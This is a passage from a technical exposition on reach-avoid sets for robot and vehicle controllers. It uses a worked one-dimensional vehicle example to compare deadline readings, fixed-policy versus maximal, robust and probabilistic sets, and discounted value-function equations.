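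Whether that matters depends on what happens after the system reaches the target. The docking simulations of Thorup and colleagues end as soon as the satellite docks, so (b) is a sensible choice. In *From Global to Local*, Smith, Deglurkar and colleagues (2026) steer a racing drone with a learned policy and switch to a different controller inside the target, because even an optimal reach-avoid policy may leave the target again. Reading (a) is the right one for a meeting at a fixed time. Reading (c) suits a robot that must pass a checkpoint and then avoid crashing while the same policy still controls it.

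### Sets and tubes

The reachability literature partly captures these differences with the terms "reachable set" and "reachable tube". *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2017), an overview of the field, defines a reachable set as the states from which the system can reach a target at exactly the final time, and a reachable tube as the states from which it can reach the target at some point within the period. The tube is often more useful in safety analysis, where the "target" is a dangerous region and a collision halfway through is as bad as one at the end.

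*Approximate Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis for a Class of Two-Timescale Systems* (2025) distinguishes three terms by when the system is in the target: *at* the final time for the reachable set, *by* the final time for the reachable tube, and *until* the final time for the stay tube. If failures are ignored, the drive policy's three-step reachable set for the target [5, 7] is [−1, 1] and its reachable tube is [−1, 7]. Its stay tube is empty because the vehicle can't remain in a target 2 units wide for three steps.

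Begzadić and colleagues apply the distinction to reach-avoid problems. They use "reach-avoid set" for reading (a) and "reach-avoid tube" for reading (b), both for the best control against the worst disturbance. Thorup and colleagues also use the term "backward reach-avoid tube". Many other authors use "set" for both readings. For example, *Physics-informed Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Reach-Avoid Analysis* (2026) uses "reach-avoid set" for arrival at any time up to T with a probability above a threshold. Fisac and colleagues give "capture basin" and "backwards reachable set" as other names for a reach-avoid set.

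Reading (c) also has a published example in *Bridging Adaptivity and Safety* (2025), a paper on fast legged robots under varying physical conditions. It defines a policy's reach-avoid set as the starts from which the policy reaches the target at some time and never fails, with no deadline. Hsu and colleagues also set no deadline but forbid failure only until arrival. For the drive policy, their set would contain every start at 7 or below, because the vehicle always lands in the target before it fails, while the 2025 paper's set would be empty, because the vehicle always passes 9 eventually.

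| Source | Name | Reading | Deadline | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | reach-avoid set | (a) | yes | one fixed policy |
| *Bridging Adaptivity and Safety* | reach-avoid set | (c) | no | one fixed policy |
| Hsu and colleagues | reach-avoid set | (b) | no | any |
| Begzadić and colleagues | reach-avoid set | (a) | yes | any |
| Begzadić and colleagues | reach-avoid tube | (b) | yes | any |
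| Thorup and colleagues | backward reach-avoid tube | (b) | yes | any |
| Smith and colleagues | reach-avoid set | (b) | yes | any |

The entry for Smith and colleagues needs two qualifications. Their definition allows any policy, but their tests simulate only the one they learned, so a start that passes belongs to that policy's set. Their definition also requires arrival strictly before step T, whereas the value function they pair with it includes step T. The strict version would exclude arrival at the third step and shrink the vehicle's set from [−1, 7] to [1, 7].

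Researchers who study random systems use clearer names. For a fixed policy, *SReachTools Kernel Module* (2020) distinguishes two problems. The terminal-hitting time problem is to find the probability that the system is in the target at the last step, and the first-hitting time problem is to find the probability that it reaches the target by the last step. Both require the system to stay within its constraints beforehand. If nothing is random, each probability is 0 or 1, and the initial states with probability 1 form the sets for (a) and (b).

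"Tube" also has another meaning. In *Lagrangian Approximations for Stochastic Reachability of a Target Tube* (2018), a target tube is a list of sets, one for each time step, and the state must be in each set at its time. Reading (a) for the vehicle corresponds to the list "at most 9, at most 9, at most 9, between 5 and 7". The target tube is part of the task, whereas a reachable tube is the solution to a task.

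Hirsch and colleagues sort the standard tasks by the same three prepositions. Reading (a) is their constrained terminal-set task and reading (b) is their reach-avoid task, while (c) is not among their five. They point out that none of the five is the most general. In particular, staying safe until T cannot be written as a reach-avoid task. Suppose the vehicle's target were the whole permitted region, every position up to 9. Under (b), each permitted start would succeed immediately, even 9, from which the next step is a failure. Under (a), the vehicle would have to be in the permitted region at step 3, so the set would be every position up to 3, which are exactly the starts that stay safe for 3 steps. *Physics-informed Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Reach-Avoid Analysis* also has to require arrival at the final time when it expresses safety this way.

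### A longer horizon

The drive policy's sets for different horizons follow from the same arithmetic.

| T | (a) | (b) | (c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | [5, 7] | [5, 7] | [5, 7] |
| 1 | [3, 5] | [3, 7] | [3, 7] |
| 2 | [1, 3] | [1, 7] | [1, 5] |
| 3 | [−1, 1] | [−1, 7] | [−1, 3] |
| 4 | [−3, −1] | [−3, 7] | [−3, 1] |

Under (b), lengthening the horizon never removes states from the set, because a run that arrives safely within 3 steps has also arrived safely within 4, whatever happens in the extra step. For a fixed policy without randomness, the set for (b) is the union of the sets for (a) over all horizons from 0 to T. Against an opponent, the tube may contain more than this union, since the opponent may be able to delay the arrival without being able to prevent it. The controller can then guarantee arrival by the deadline, but not that it will be in the target at any particular time.

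Under (a), the set moves as T changes. A start at 2 is in the set for T = 2 but not for T = 3, because the vehicle overshoots with the extra step. Under (c), an extra step gives the vehicle both more time to arrive and more time to fail. Between T = 3 and T = 4, the set gains the starts from −3 to just below −1 and loses those from just above 1 to 3.

Thorup and colleagues use the growth under (b). Once their satellite is inside the tube, the controller looks for the shortest remaining time for which the current state still belongs to the tube, and steers as if that were the deadline. They trained their network for a 10-second horizon but let the simulations of the two-dimensional problem run for 90 seconds. One of their examples starts outside the learned 10-second tube but inside a 25-second tube computed on a grid, so the satellite may still reach its target if it has more than 10 seconds.

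The set for (b) is certain to grow only if a longer deadline leaves the policy's actions unchanged. Suppose a policy adds 4 while more than 3 steps remain and 2 afterwards. With T = 3 it matches the drive policy, and a vehicle that starts at 4 moves to 6, inside the target. With T = 4 the vehicle first moves from 4 to 8, past the target, and never arrives, so the longer deadline removes position 4 from the set. The running policy of He and colleagues also observes the time left, and several of its rewards for being near the goal count only in the last one or two seconds of an episode, so it may well take a different path with 9 seconds left than with 7.

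### Time left as part of the state

The definition by He and colleagues contains T − t, but the set's name, RA^π(Θ; F), has no time index. If the set were read as a set of positions, it would be ambiguous, because whether a position belongs can depend on how many steps are left. The drive policy takes the vehicle from 0 to 6 with 3 steps left, so 0 belongs under (a). With 2 steps left, the vehicle only gets to 4, so 0 doesn't belong.

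One can fix this by writing a separate set for each t or by adding the number of remaining steps, m, to the state. With the second fix, the vehicle's state is the pair (x, m), and each step changes it to (x + π(x, m), m − 1). Under (a), the drive policy's set contains every pair for which x + 2m is between 5 and 7, including (0, 3) and its successor (2, 2). A monitor that kept comparing the vehicle's position with the three-step set [−1, 1] would raise a false alarm at position 2.

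Either method works for the drive policy, whose actions don't depend on time. A policy that observes the time left can return different actions at the same position, so the state has to include time. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) explains that a learning system without this information can't distinguish states that differ only in the remaining time, so episodes appear to end at random, in any state. The paper adds the remaining time, T − t, to the learner's representation of the state. Omidi and colleagues describe a similar case in which the missing information is about the past. Policies from earlier work depend on the current state alone only if that state includes a yes-or-no record of whether the system has already failed.

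In discrete time, adding the time also makes (a) a special case of (b). If the target consists of the pairs with x between 5 and 7 and m = 0, the vehicle can only reach it at the last step, so "by the deadline" and "at the deadline" mean the same thing. This doesn't work for Hirsch and colleagues, because their time is continuous and their targets must be open regions of space and time, and a single instant isn't open. Their general formulation therefore has a separate set for the final moment.

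The robot's running policy takes the time left as an input, but the network that predicts its failures does not. That network's inputs are the body's linear and angular velocity, the position of the goal, and the 11 distances to obstacles. Suppose the robot is 5 metres from the goal on open ground and must cover 4.5 metres to count as having arrived. At its top speed of 3.1 metres per second, it cannot do this in 1 second but should easily do it in 6. Under (a), the state is therefore outside the set with 1 second left and probably inside it with 6. If the velocities and distances are the same, the network returns the same number in both cases, so the number's sign is wrong in one of them. This may matter little for preventing collisions, since running out of time on open ground does not damage the robot.

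## One policy compared with the best policy, with disturbances, and with chance

The definition by He and colleagues covers a single policy in a system without randomness. Engineers also use three related sets, which replace the policy with the best possible control, add a disturbance, or require success only with a certain probability. The table gives all four for the vehicle on a line, with 3 steps and reading (b), which requires the vehicle to arrive by the deadline without failing first. The symbol ∃ means "there exists" and ∀ means "for every".

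| Set | A start belongs if | Vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| policy-conditioned | the drive policy succeeds | [−1, 7] |
| maximal | ∃ moves between −2 and 2 that succeed | [−1, 9] |
| robust | ∀ disturbances of up to 0.5 per step, the drive policy succeeds | 2, [3.5, 4.5] and [5, 7] |
| probabilistic, p = 0.8 | the drive policy succeeds with probability at least 0.8 under random disturbances | about [−0.56, 4.7] and [5, 7] |

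### The best control

Suppose the vehicle can move by any amount between −2 and 2 at each step. In 3 steps it can advance by at most 6, so it can reach 5, the near edge of the target, only if it starts at −1 or above. From any position between 7 and 9, it can reverse to 7, the far edge of the target, in one step. A vehicle that starts above 9 has already failed. The maximal set is therefore [−1, 9].

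Position 8 is in the maximal set but not in the drive policy's set. A vehicle starting there would have arrived if it had reversed, so the policy caused the failure. No policy succeeds from a state outside the maximal set. After a failed test run, an engineer can therefore check whether the starting state is in the maximal set. If it is, a better policy can fix the problem. Otherwise the engineer has to change the task or the machine, for example by extending the deadline or fitting a stronger motor.

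Being outside a reach-avoid set means only that the system will either fail or not arrive in time. A crash may still be avoidable, even outside the maximal set. For example, −5 is in neither set because a vehicle there cannot reach the target in 3 steps, but the vehicle can park there safely.

In the robot of He and colleagues, a slower recovery policy takes over from the running policy and steers towards velocities at which the network predicts success again. This can help only because some states outside the running policy's set are ones from which another policy can still rescue the robot.

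A single policy can succeed from every state in the maximal set. For the vehicle, one such policy adds 2 to the position when it is below 5, stays still in the target, and subtracts 2 when the position is above 7. Without disturbances, such a policy always exists if its actions may depend on the time left, because at each step it can take the first action of a plan that succeeds in that time.

### Disturbances

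If wind or wheel slip adds a disturbance d between −0.5 and 0.5 at each step, the drive policy moves the vehicle by between 1.5 and 2.5. A start belongs to the robust set if the vehicle arrives whatever the disturbances are. Working backwards from the target gives this set.

With no steps left, the vehicle must already be in [5, 7]. With one step left, a vehicle at x can land anywhere from x + 1.5 to x + 2.5, and this whole interval must lie inside the target, so x must be in [3.5, 4.5]. With two steps left, the landing interval must lie inside [3.5, 4.5] or inside [5, 7], since a vehicle that lands in the gap between them may miss the target. The landing interval is 1 unit wide, so it fits into [3.5, 4.5] only if x is 2. With three steps left, the landing interval would have to fit into the single point 2, which is impossible, so the third step adds no new starts. The robust set consists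 of the point 2 and the intervals [3.5, 4.5] and [5, 7].

The vehicle can now jump over the target, which was impossible with steps of exactly 2 because the target is 2 units wide. From 4.8, for example, a disturbance of 0.5 takes it to 7.3, and the drive policy never turns back. Position 3 is no longer in the reach-avoid set either, because a disturbance of −0.2 takes the vehicle from 3 to 4.8. From −1, the vehicle can miss the deadline, since three disturbances of −0.5 leave it at only 3.5 when time runs out.

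Most of this loss again comes from the policy. A controller that measures the position before each step and can make any move between −2 and 2 can guarantee arrival from every start in [0.5, 9]. It can advance by at least 1.5 per step, and once it is close enough, it aims at 6 and lands between 5.5 and 6.5. This larger set is the maximal robust set. No policy can bring the system safely to its target from a state outside this set under the worst disturbances. *Learning Predictive Safety Filter via Decomposition of Robust Invariant Set* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2023) defines the robust set of one policy and the maximal robust set side by side.

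*Winning a Won Game* (2026) also requires the system to stay in the target. It first computes the largest part of the target where a controller can keep the system despite any disturbance, and then the maximal robust set for reaching that part. The vehicle can stay in the target by aiming at 6 at every step, so the whole of [5, 7] qualifies. If the disturbance could exceed 1, it could push the vehicle out wherever the controller aimed, so no part of the target would qualify.

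### Which side reacts to the other

If the controller is free to choose its moves, the robust set also depends on whether it learns the disturbance before it moves. Suppose the target runs only from 5.8 to 6.2 and the vehicle has one step left from position 5. If the controller learns the disturbance first, it has a successful move for every disturbance. For example, if the disturbance is 0.5, it moves by 0.5 and lands on 6. But if the controller has to move first, the disturbance can push the vehicle 0.5 to either side of the point it aimed at. Those two landing points are 1 unit apart and the target is only 0.4 wide, so no single move succeeds against every disturbance.

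Begzadić and colleagues include a start in the set if, for every disturbance strategy λ, some control signal u succeeds against it. The controller chooses u knowing λ, but λ is a rule for responding to u, so the disturbance still reacts to the control. With the narrow target, one such rule is to push forward by 0.5 if the controller aims at 6 or beyond, and backward by 0.5 otherwise. Every move from 5 loses against this rule, so 5 is outside the set.

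The rule must be non-anticipative, meaning that if two control signals are identical up to some moment, the disturbances must be too. *Control Synthesis for Multiple Reach-Avoid Tasks via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2025) describes an environment in which each disturbance can depend on all of the control so far. In discrete time, the control comes before the disturbance in each step, which *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2026) calls an "informational advantage" for the disturbance. Real wind does not depend on the control in this way, so a guarantee against such disturbances is stronger than most robots need.

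For a fixed policy without randomness, it makes no difference whether the disturbance reacts or is fixed in advance. From a known start, any reacting strategy produces one sequence of pushes against the drive policy, and choosing those pushes beforehand would produce the same run. This would not hold for a policy that randomised its moves, because only a reacting disturbance could respond to the outcome of each random choice.

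### Chance

The robust set excludes a start if even one sequence of disturbances leads to failure, however improbable that sequence is. If the probabilities of the disturbances are known, one can instead ask how likely success is. *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees* (Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues, 2022) considers a system in which the next state depends on the current state, the policy's action and a random disturbance with a known distribution. Together these determine the probability that a trajectory from a given start reaches the target at some time without having been in the failure set up to then. That probability must be at least p.

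Suppose the vehicle's disturbance d is drawn uniformly from −0.5 to 0.5, independently at each step. From 4.8, the drive policy takes the vehicle to 6.8 + d, which is in the target if d is at most 0.2. The values from −0.5 to 0.2 make up 0.7 of the range, and a vehicle that overshoots never comes back, so the probability of success is 0.7.

The same reasoning gives a success probability of 5.5 − x for any start x between 4.5 and 5. From 3, the vehicle lands somewhere between 4.5 and 5.5. Half the time it lands at 5 or beyond and has arrived. Otherwise it lands between 4.5 and 5, where its chance of success is 0.75 on average. Its chance of success from 3 is therefore 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.875, although 3 is outside the robust set.

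For p = 0.8, a start x just below the target must satisfy 5.5 − x ≥ 0.8, so x can be at most 4.7. At the lower end, a vehicle that starts at −0.56 arrives in time if its three disturbances add up to at least −0.44, which has a probability of about 0.8. The chance of success is at least 0.8 between −0.56 and 4.7, and it is 1 inside the target.

Žikelić and colleagues set no deadline. They require success with probability at least p from every state in a given initial set, so this set must lie inside the policy's probabilistic set. They can verify an existing policy or train one to meet the requirement, and in both cases they prove the bound with a certificate, a second function that a program can check.

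*Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (Pan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines the p-reach-avoid set of a single policy and the largest such set, which contains every state from which at least one policy succeeds with probability p or more. Its motivating example is a warehouse vehicle that has to reach a loading dock without hitting workers while using as little battery power as possible. Inside the largest set, the objective is to minimise the cost while keeping the probability of success at p or above. Outside it, no policy can achieve p, so the objective is to maximise the probability of success.

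*Physics-informed Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Reach-Avoid Analysis* also allows any control but requires a success probability strictly greater than p. The strict inequality matters only for starts where that probability equals p. From −1, for example, the drive policy succeeds with probability exactly 0.5.

The best policy under random disturbances may depend on the time left. *Maximizing Reach-Avoid Probabilities for Linear Stochastic Systems via Control Architectures* (2026) simulates a quadcopter that has 40 steps to reach its target through a small passage. The quadcopter stays in a corner for 10 steps, waiting for the noise to push it into a better position. Omidi and colleagues maximise the probability of arrival over an infinite horizon while keeping the probability of failure small. They give an example in which the best time-dependent policy outperforms every policy that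 depends only on the state by a probability arbitrarily close to 1. The largest reach-avoid set therefore depends on which policies are allowed.

*Temporal Difference Learning of Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Value Functions* (Fontanari, Crestaz and colleagues, 2026) gives a more extreme example of the gap between worst-case and probabilistic results. The state is a single number x that follows x' = 1.01x + 0.01(u + w), where the control u lies between −1 and 1 and the disturbance w between −4 and 4. The target is the interval (−2, −1], and any state at or below −2 is a failure. A disturbance of 4 overpowers the control and pushes the state away from the target, so the robust set contains only the target itself. But w comes from a bell-shaped distribution with a standard deviation of 1, which makes a long series of values near 4 extremely unlikely. The control therefore reaches the target with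 high probability from a larger region.

The worst case becomes useless when the disturbance has an unbounded distribution, such as a normal distribution. Suppose the vehicle's disturbance is normal with a standard deviation of 0.25. From 4, the vehicle reaches the target in one step unless the disturbance is more than four standard deviations from zero, so it succeeds more than 99.99% of the time. But from every start outside the target, including 4, some possible disturbances carry the vehicle past the target, so the robust set shrinks to the target itself, [5, 7].

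### Which sets contain which

A policy's set lies inside the maximal set if the definition of the maximal set allows all of the policy's actions, because the policy itself is then a control that succeeds. The robust set lies inside the policy's undisturbed set if zero is one of the allowed disturbances. The robust set also lies inside the probabilistic set for every p if the random disturbance never exceeds the limit used for the robust set. Raising p can only remove states from the probabilistic set.

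In general, neither the undisturbed set nor the probabilistic one contains the other. Position 4.8 is in the drive policy's undisturbed set but not in its set for p = 0.8. Noise can also help the vehicle reach the target. From −1.2, the undisturbed vehicle is at 4.8 when its time runs out, so −1.2 is not even in the maximal set. Random disturbances move the vehicle at least 0.2 farther about 35% of the time, so −1.2 is in the set for p = 0.3.

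For p = 1, the drive policy's probabilistic set is the same as its robust set, but in other cases the two can differ. If the target excluded its far edge, 7, a vehicle starting at 4.5 would miss it only when the disturbance was exactly 0.5. That single value has probability 0, so 4.5 would be in the probabilistic set for p = 1 but not in the robust set.

These inclusions hold for exact sets but can fail for learned ones. Fontanari and colleagues tested an existing method, Lipschitz Continuous Reachability Learning, which trains a network to produce the worst disturbance. Every state in a true robust set has a success probability of 1, but the method accepted some states with simulated success rates below 99%. They suggest that the trained disturbance may not have been the worst possible in one of their tasks.

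### Reasons for and against fixing the policy

To compute the maximal set, a program has to find the action in each state that leads to the best next state. This is a large search for He and colleagues' robot, whose actions have 12 components. With a fixed policy, the program only has to check one next state. Fixing the policy also let He and colleagues record data first and train the network afterwards. In Hsu and colleagues' method, the value and the controller change together during training, which He and colleagues consider less stable.

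They also mention an "identifiability issue" with the maximal set, probably meaning that recorded runs of one policy may not show which positions are in that set. The drive policy never reverses, so no number of its recorded runs could show that position 8 is in the maximal set, but a single run is enough to show that 8 is outside the drive policy's own set.

He and colleagues don't compute the maximal set to test these advantages, but Fontanari and colleagues provide some evidence for them. One of their tasks is Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that has to hop forward without falling. The existing worst-case method struggled to find a controller for it, so they supplied a trained policy and had the method learn only the disturbance and the set. This took 361 seconds on average, against 3,175 seconds for a drone race in which the method also had to learn the controller. The tasks differ,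 so the times are only roughly comparable, but fixing the policy made the harder Hopper task manageable.

The distinction also matters for safety. An operator who checked the drive policy against the maximal set would accept a start at 8, and the vehicle would crash. Using one policy's set in place of the maximal set is safer, because the only possible error is to reject states from which some other policy would have succeeded.

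The main drawback is that the set belongs to one policy and has to be recomputed when that policy changes, even slightly. For example, if the drive policy adds 2.1 instead of 2, its undisturbed set becomes [−1.3, 0.7], [0.8, 2.8], [2.9, 4.9] and [5, 7]. The faster vehicle can start further back, but it jumps over the target from 4.95, where the old policy succeeded. The old set includes 4.95, so using it for the new policy would wrongly predict success from there. The maximal set doesn't need to be recomputed when the policy changes, because it depends only on the task, the dynamics and the allowed actions.

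Some training methods guarantee that the set never loses a state, though ordinary retraining for speed or comfort does not. The method of Li, Hu and colleagues alternates between finding the worst disturbances for the current policy and improving the policy against them. They prove, for equations with a discount factor, that each new policy's value is at least as good as the previous policy's in every state, so its robust set contains the previous set. But the method has to solve for the value again in every round, and the exact procedure is impractical when the states are continuous.

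Recomputing the set can take hours. For a single policy, Fontanari and colleagues needed about 2.8 hours for the drone race and 8.5 hours for Hopper, and most of that time went to training the network. They think smaller datasets might be enough but have not confirmed this. They say their method's most important limitation is that it needs an existing policy, and they plan to learn the policy and the probabilities together.

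He and colleagues also used their network and recovery policy to protect a different running policy, which they had trained with constrained PPO. With its normal speed reward, this policy's collisions fell from 9.1% of runs to 2.8%. It is unclear whether they trained a new network for it. If they reused the old one, it was predicting the failures of a policy that was no longer in control. The improvement would then show that the network gives useful warnings of danger, but not that its reach-avoid set was correct for the new policy.

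## The value function whose sign marks membership

A fixed policy produces one run from each state, so a program could store a yes or no for every state. Engineers usually store a number instead, the reach-avoid value V(s), which is zero or negative for members of the set and positive for all other states. A program can compute V backwards from the deadline, and a neural network can learn to approximate it. One common version of the equation for V has wrong solutions as well as the right one, and the usual fix leaves some members out of the set.

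### Scoring a run

Under reading (b), the system may arrive at any step k up to T. For each k, take the larger of two numbers: the target margin at step k, and the worst (largest) failure margin from step 0 to step k. The value is the smallest result over all k:

V(s) = min over k = 0, …, T of max{ l(s_k), max over j = 0, …, k of g(s_j) }.

Here s_0 is s, and s_1, s_2 and so on are the states that follow under the policy. Hsu and colleagues use the same score without a deadline and then minimise it over all controls. The numbers below are for the drive policy starting from position 0.

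| Step | Position | l | Worst g so far | Larger of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 | −9 | 5 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | −7 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | −5 | 1 |
| 3 | 6 | −1 | −3 | −1 |

The smallest entry in the last column is −1, so V(0) = −1 and position 0 is in the set.

The sign of V(s) always marks membership correctly. If V(s) is zero or negative, both numbers are zero or negative at some step k, so the vehicle is in the target at that step and has not failed on the way. Conversely, if the vehicle arrives safely at step k, both numbers are zero or negative for that k, so V(s) is too.

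A state is not in the set if the vehicle reaches the target only after a failure. Suppose another policy takes the vehicle from 8 to 10 and then back to 6. At 6 the target margin is −1, but the worst failure margin so far is 1, from position 10. The larger of these two margins is 1 at the first step, 3 at the second and 1 at the third. The value is the minimum of the three, which is 1, so position 8 is outside the set.

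### Working backwards from the deadline

Let V_k(s) be the value with k steps left. With no steps left, the vehicle must already be in the target and must not have failed, so V_0(s) = max{l(s), g(s)}.

With k + 1 steps left, there are two possibilities. If the vehicle arrives now, the score is max{l(s), g(s)}. If it arrives later, the score is max{g(s), V_k(s')}, where s' is the next state under the policy. The failure margin g(s) appears in both because a failure now rules out success at any later step. The value is the smaller of the two scores, which simplifies to

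V_{k+1}(s) = max{ g(s), min{ l(s), V_k(s') } }.

For the drive policy, V_0(6) = −1. Then V_1(4) = max{−5, min{1, −1}} = −1, and likewise V_2(2) = −1 and V_3(0) = −1. For the maximal set, the lowest value of V_k among all possible next states replaces V_k(s').

Under reading (a), arrival counts only at the deadline, so the recursion no longer includes a term for arriving now. It becomes V_{k+1}(s) = max{g(s), V_k(s')}, with the same V_0.

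Reading (c) needs two numbers for each state because the vehicle must keep avoiding failure after it arrives. The first is the smallest target margin along the run, given by R_0 = l and R_{k+1}(s) = min{l(s), R_k(s')}. The second is the largest failure margin, given by W_0 = g and W_{k+1}(s) = max{g(s), W_k(s')}. The value is max{R_T(s), W_T(s)}. The two numbers must be computed separately because, if the vehicle arrives now, only the later failure margins still matter, and a combined value would already have mixed them with the later target margins.

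| Start (drive policy, T = 3) | (a) | (b) | (c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 2 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| 4 | 3 | −1 | 1 |
| 6 | 5 | −1 | 3 |

He and colleagues define their set by reading (a), but their equation for its value matches reading (b). They take the equation from Hsu and colleagues, whose proof concerns arrival at any time. Under the drive policy, for example, the definition excludes position 2, while the equation gives it the value −1. The definition and the equation agree for a policy that always stays at the goal once it arrives, but the rewards do not guarantee that the robot will stay there.

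### An equation with false solutions

He and colleagues also drop the number of remaining steps, as Hsu and colleagues do, and write

V(s) = max{ g(s), min{ l(s), V(s') } }.

Without a deadline, the correct value satisfies this equation, but other functions may satisfy it too. For example, a robot parked 5 metres outside its target and 2 metres from the nearest obstacle, with a policy that never moves it, has l = 5, g = −2 and s' = s, so the equation becomes V = max{−2, min{5, V}}. The correct value is 5, since the robot never gets closer to its target. But −1 is also a solution, because min{5, −1} is −1 and max{−2, −1} is −1, and so is every other number from −2 to 5. The solution −1 puts the robot in the reach-avoid set although it will never reach its target.

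A negative value at one state is consistent with the equation as long as the next state's value is equally negative, and here the next state is the same state. The equation therefore does not require the robot ever to arrive. *A Minimum Discounted Reward Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Computing Reachable Sets* (2018) points out a similar defect, that any sufficiently low constant solves an equation of the same kind. If failures are ignored, for example, the vehicle's equation is V(s) = min{l(s), V(s')}. Since l is never below −1, V = −5 everywhere is a solution, which would put every position on the line in the set.

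Standing still is not the only cause. In *Certifiable Reachability Learning Using a New Lipschitz Continuous Value Function*, Li, Lee and colleagues (2024) use the same one-dimensional system as Fontanari and colleagues, x' = 1.01x + 0.01(u + d), but keep the disturbance d between −0.5 and 0.5. The state must again get below −1 without falling to −2. At 0.5, the outward drift and the worst disturbance together exactly cancel the strongest control, so the correct set lies strictly between −2 and 0.5. They construct another solution of the same undiscounted equation, and its sign gives a different set.

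The recursion with a step count avoids this problem because it starts from V_0 = max{l, g}. For the parked robot, V_0 and every later V_k are 5. If a program started from −1 instead, the value would stay at −1. *Solving Reach- and Stabilize-Avoid Problems Using Discounted Reachability* (Li, Gong and Herbert, 2025) describes the need for a correct starting function as a major drawback of finite-horizon methods. This drawback matters less for a fixed policy with a known deadline, since the correct starting function is max{l, g}.

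The equation used by He and colleagues contains no deadline, but during training they supply the correct end value for each recorded run. They set the value after the last step of each episode to +∞, so min{l, +∞} equals l and the last state gets the value max{g, l}.

### Discounting

Ordinary reinforcement learning multiplies the later rewards in its sum by powers of the discount factor γ, which is enough to give its equation a unique solution. The reach-avoid equation contains no sum, so Hsu and colleagues introduce the discount in another way:

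V_γ(s) = γ max{ g(s), min{ l(s), V_γ(s') } } + (1 − γ) max{ l(s), g(s) }.

γ can be interpreted as the probability that the episode continues. With probability 1 − γ, the episode ends immediately and the current state alone determines the score.

For the parked robot with γ = 0.9, the right-hand side turns −1 into 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × 5 = −0.4, so −1 no longer solves the equation. Putting −0.4 back in gives 0.14, and further rounds bring the value closer to 5, the only solution. The error falls from 6 to 5.4 to 4.86, and keeps shrinking by 10% each round.

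This works for every system with bounded margins because the right-hand side is a contraction, meaning that it brings any two candidate functions closer together. Let D be the smallest bound on the difference between two candidates across all states. Taking the minimum with l(s) and then the maximum with g(s) cannot widen the gap between their values at s'. Multiplying by γ shrinks the gap, and the last term is the same for both, so after one round they differ by at most γD. If both candidates are solutions, the round leaves them unchanged, so D ≤ γD and D must be 0. The solution is therefore unique, and by Banach's fixed-point theorem, repeating the calculation from any bounded starting function converges to it. Without the discount, the factor is 1 and the gap need not shrink.

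A discount factor close to 1 makes this slow. Reducing an initial error by a factor of 1,000 takes at most 66 rounds with γ = 0.9, but this limit rises to 688 rounds with γ = 0.99 and about 69,000 with γ = 0.9999. Hsu and colleagues found that their network could not learn the value well if they started at 0.99, so in several experiments they started at 0.8 and halved the distance to 1 at each stage, up to a limit of 0.999999. With the 0.999999 that He and colleagues used throughout, discounting alone might take almost 700,000 rounds to halve an error, so the correct value at the end of each episode probably did much more to exclude false solutions.

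### Why the discounted set is too small

The added term max{l(s), g(s)} is the score for arriving immediately. It is never lower than the score that also allows later arrival, so mixing it in can only raise the value. Some members then get a positive value and are excluded from the set.

| Position | Undiscounted value | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 4 | −1 | −0.8 | −0.98 |
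| 2 | −1 | −0.42 | −0.94 |
| 0 | −1 | 0.122 | −0.88 |

With γ = 0.9, the value at 4 is 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × 1 = −0.8, because l is 1 there. At 2 it is 0.9 × (−0.8) + 0.1 × 3 = −0.42, and at 0 it is 0.9 × (−0.42) + 0.1 × 5 = 0.122. The positive value excludes position 0 from the discounted set, although the drive policy takes the vehicle from there to the middle of the target. The set includes position 0 only when γ is above about 0.912.

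The discounted set can also have gaps. With γ = 0.9 it consists of [3.2, 7] and roughly [1.58, 2.68], whereas the exact set for three steps is [−1, 7]. Position 3 is missing because the vehicle lands at 5, on the edge of the target, where the margin is 0, so any positive contribution from the starting position makes the value positive.

He et al. write that the discounted value is "always an under-approximation" of the exact one. This is true of the set but not of the value, since −0.8 is greater than −1. They conclude that a state with a discounted value of zero or below belongs to the set. This is correct for reading (b) without a deadline, but not always for the set they define. Position 4 has the value −0.8, but with T = 3 the drive policy has taken the vehicle to 10 by the deadline. With γ = 0.99, position −2 has a value of about −0.80, although the vehicle needs four steps to reach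 the target from there. A program can preserve the deadline by applying the discounted formula T times from V_0.

Hsu and colleagues prove that the discounted set never shrinks when γ increases, and that it approaches the exact set as γ approaches 1. The proof assumes that the exact set has a nonempty interior and that the exact value is not constant around any state where that value is 0. In a test on a grid of 81 by 241 cells, the discounted set for their upward-moving point was hardly larger than the target at first and grew towards the exact set as γ increased.

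The condition on the value excludes some plausible policies. Suppose the vehicle moves forward by 2 from any position below 5, but stops at 5 instead of passing it, and never moves from 5 or beyond. Without a deadline, every start below 5 belongs to the exact set and has value 0. But for every γ below 1, the discounted value at these starts is positive, so the discounted set is only [5, 7]. A policy that aims for the middle of the target avoids this problem.

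The same kind of discount can label unsafe states as safe when the vehicle only has to stay safe, with no target to reach. The equation is then V(s) = γ max{g(s), V(s')} + (1 − γ) g(s). Suppose the vehicle adds 2 at each step until it parks at 10. From 4, it passes through 6 and 8 and fails at 10. With γ = 0.9, the values at 10, 8, 6 and 4 are 1, 0.8, 0.42 and −0.122, so position 4 wrongly counts as safe. If an episode ends early, a vehicle that has not yet failed passes the safety test, but one that has not yet reached its target fails the reach-avoid test. Hsu and colleagues therefore present the guarantee of a conservative set as an advantage over the earlier safety-only method.

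### A discount that keeps the set exact

The 2024 paper by Li, Lee and colleagues moves the discount inside the minimum. For a fixed policy, and with the signs converted to those of the vehicle example, their equation is

V(s) = max{ g(s), min{ l(s), γ V(s') } }.

This multiplies the margins at step k by γ^k before comparing them. Multiplying by a positive number never changes a sign, so a safe arrival gives a negative value whatever γ is. For the drive policy with γ = 0.9, the values at positions 6, 4, 2 and 0 are −1, −0.9, −0.81 and −0.729, so position 0 stays in the set. The equation is also a contraction with a unique solution. The method doesn't need to raise γ in stages. According to the paper, this should in theory reduce the computing time to 1/N of the older method's if that method uses N stages.

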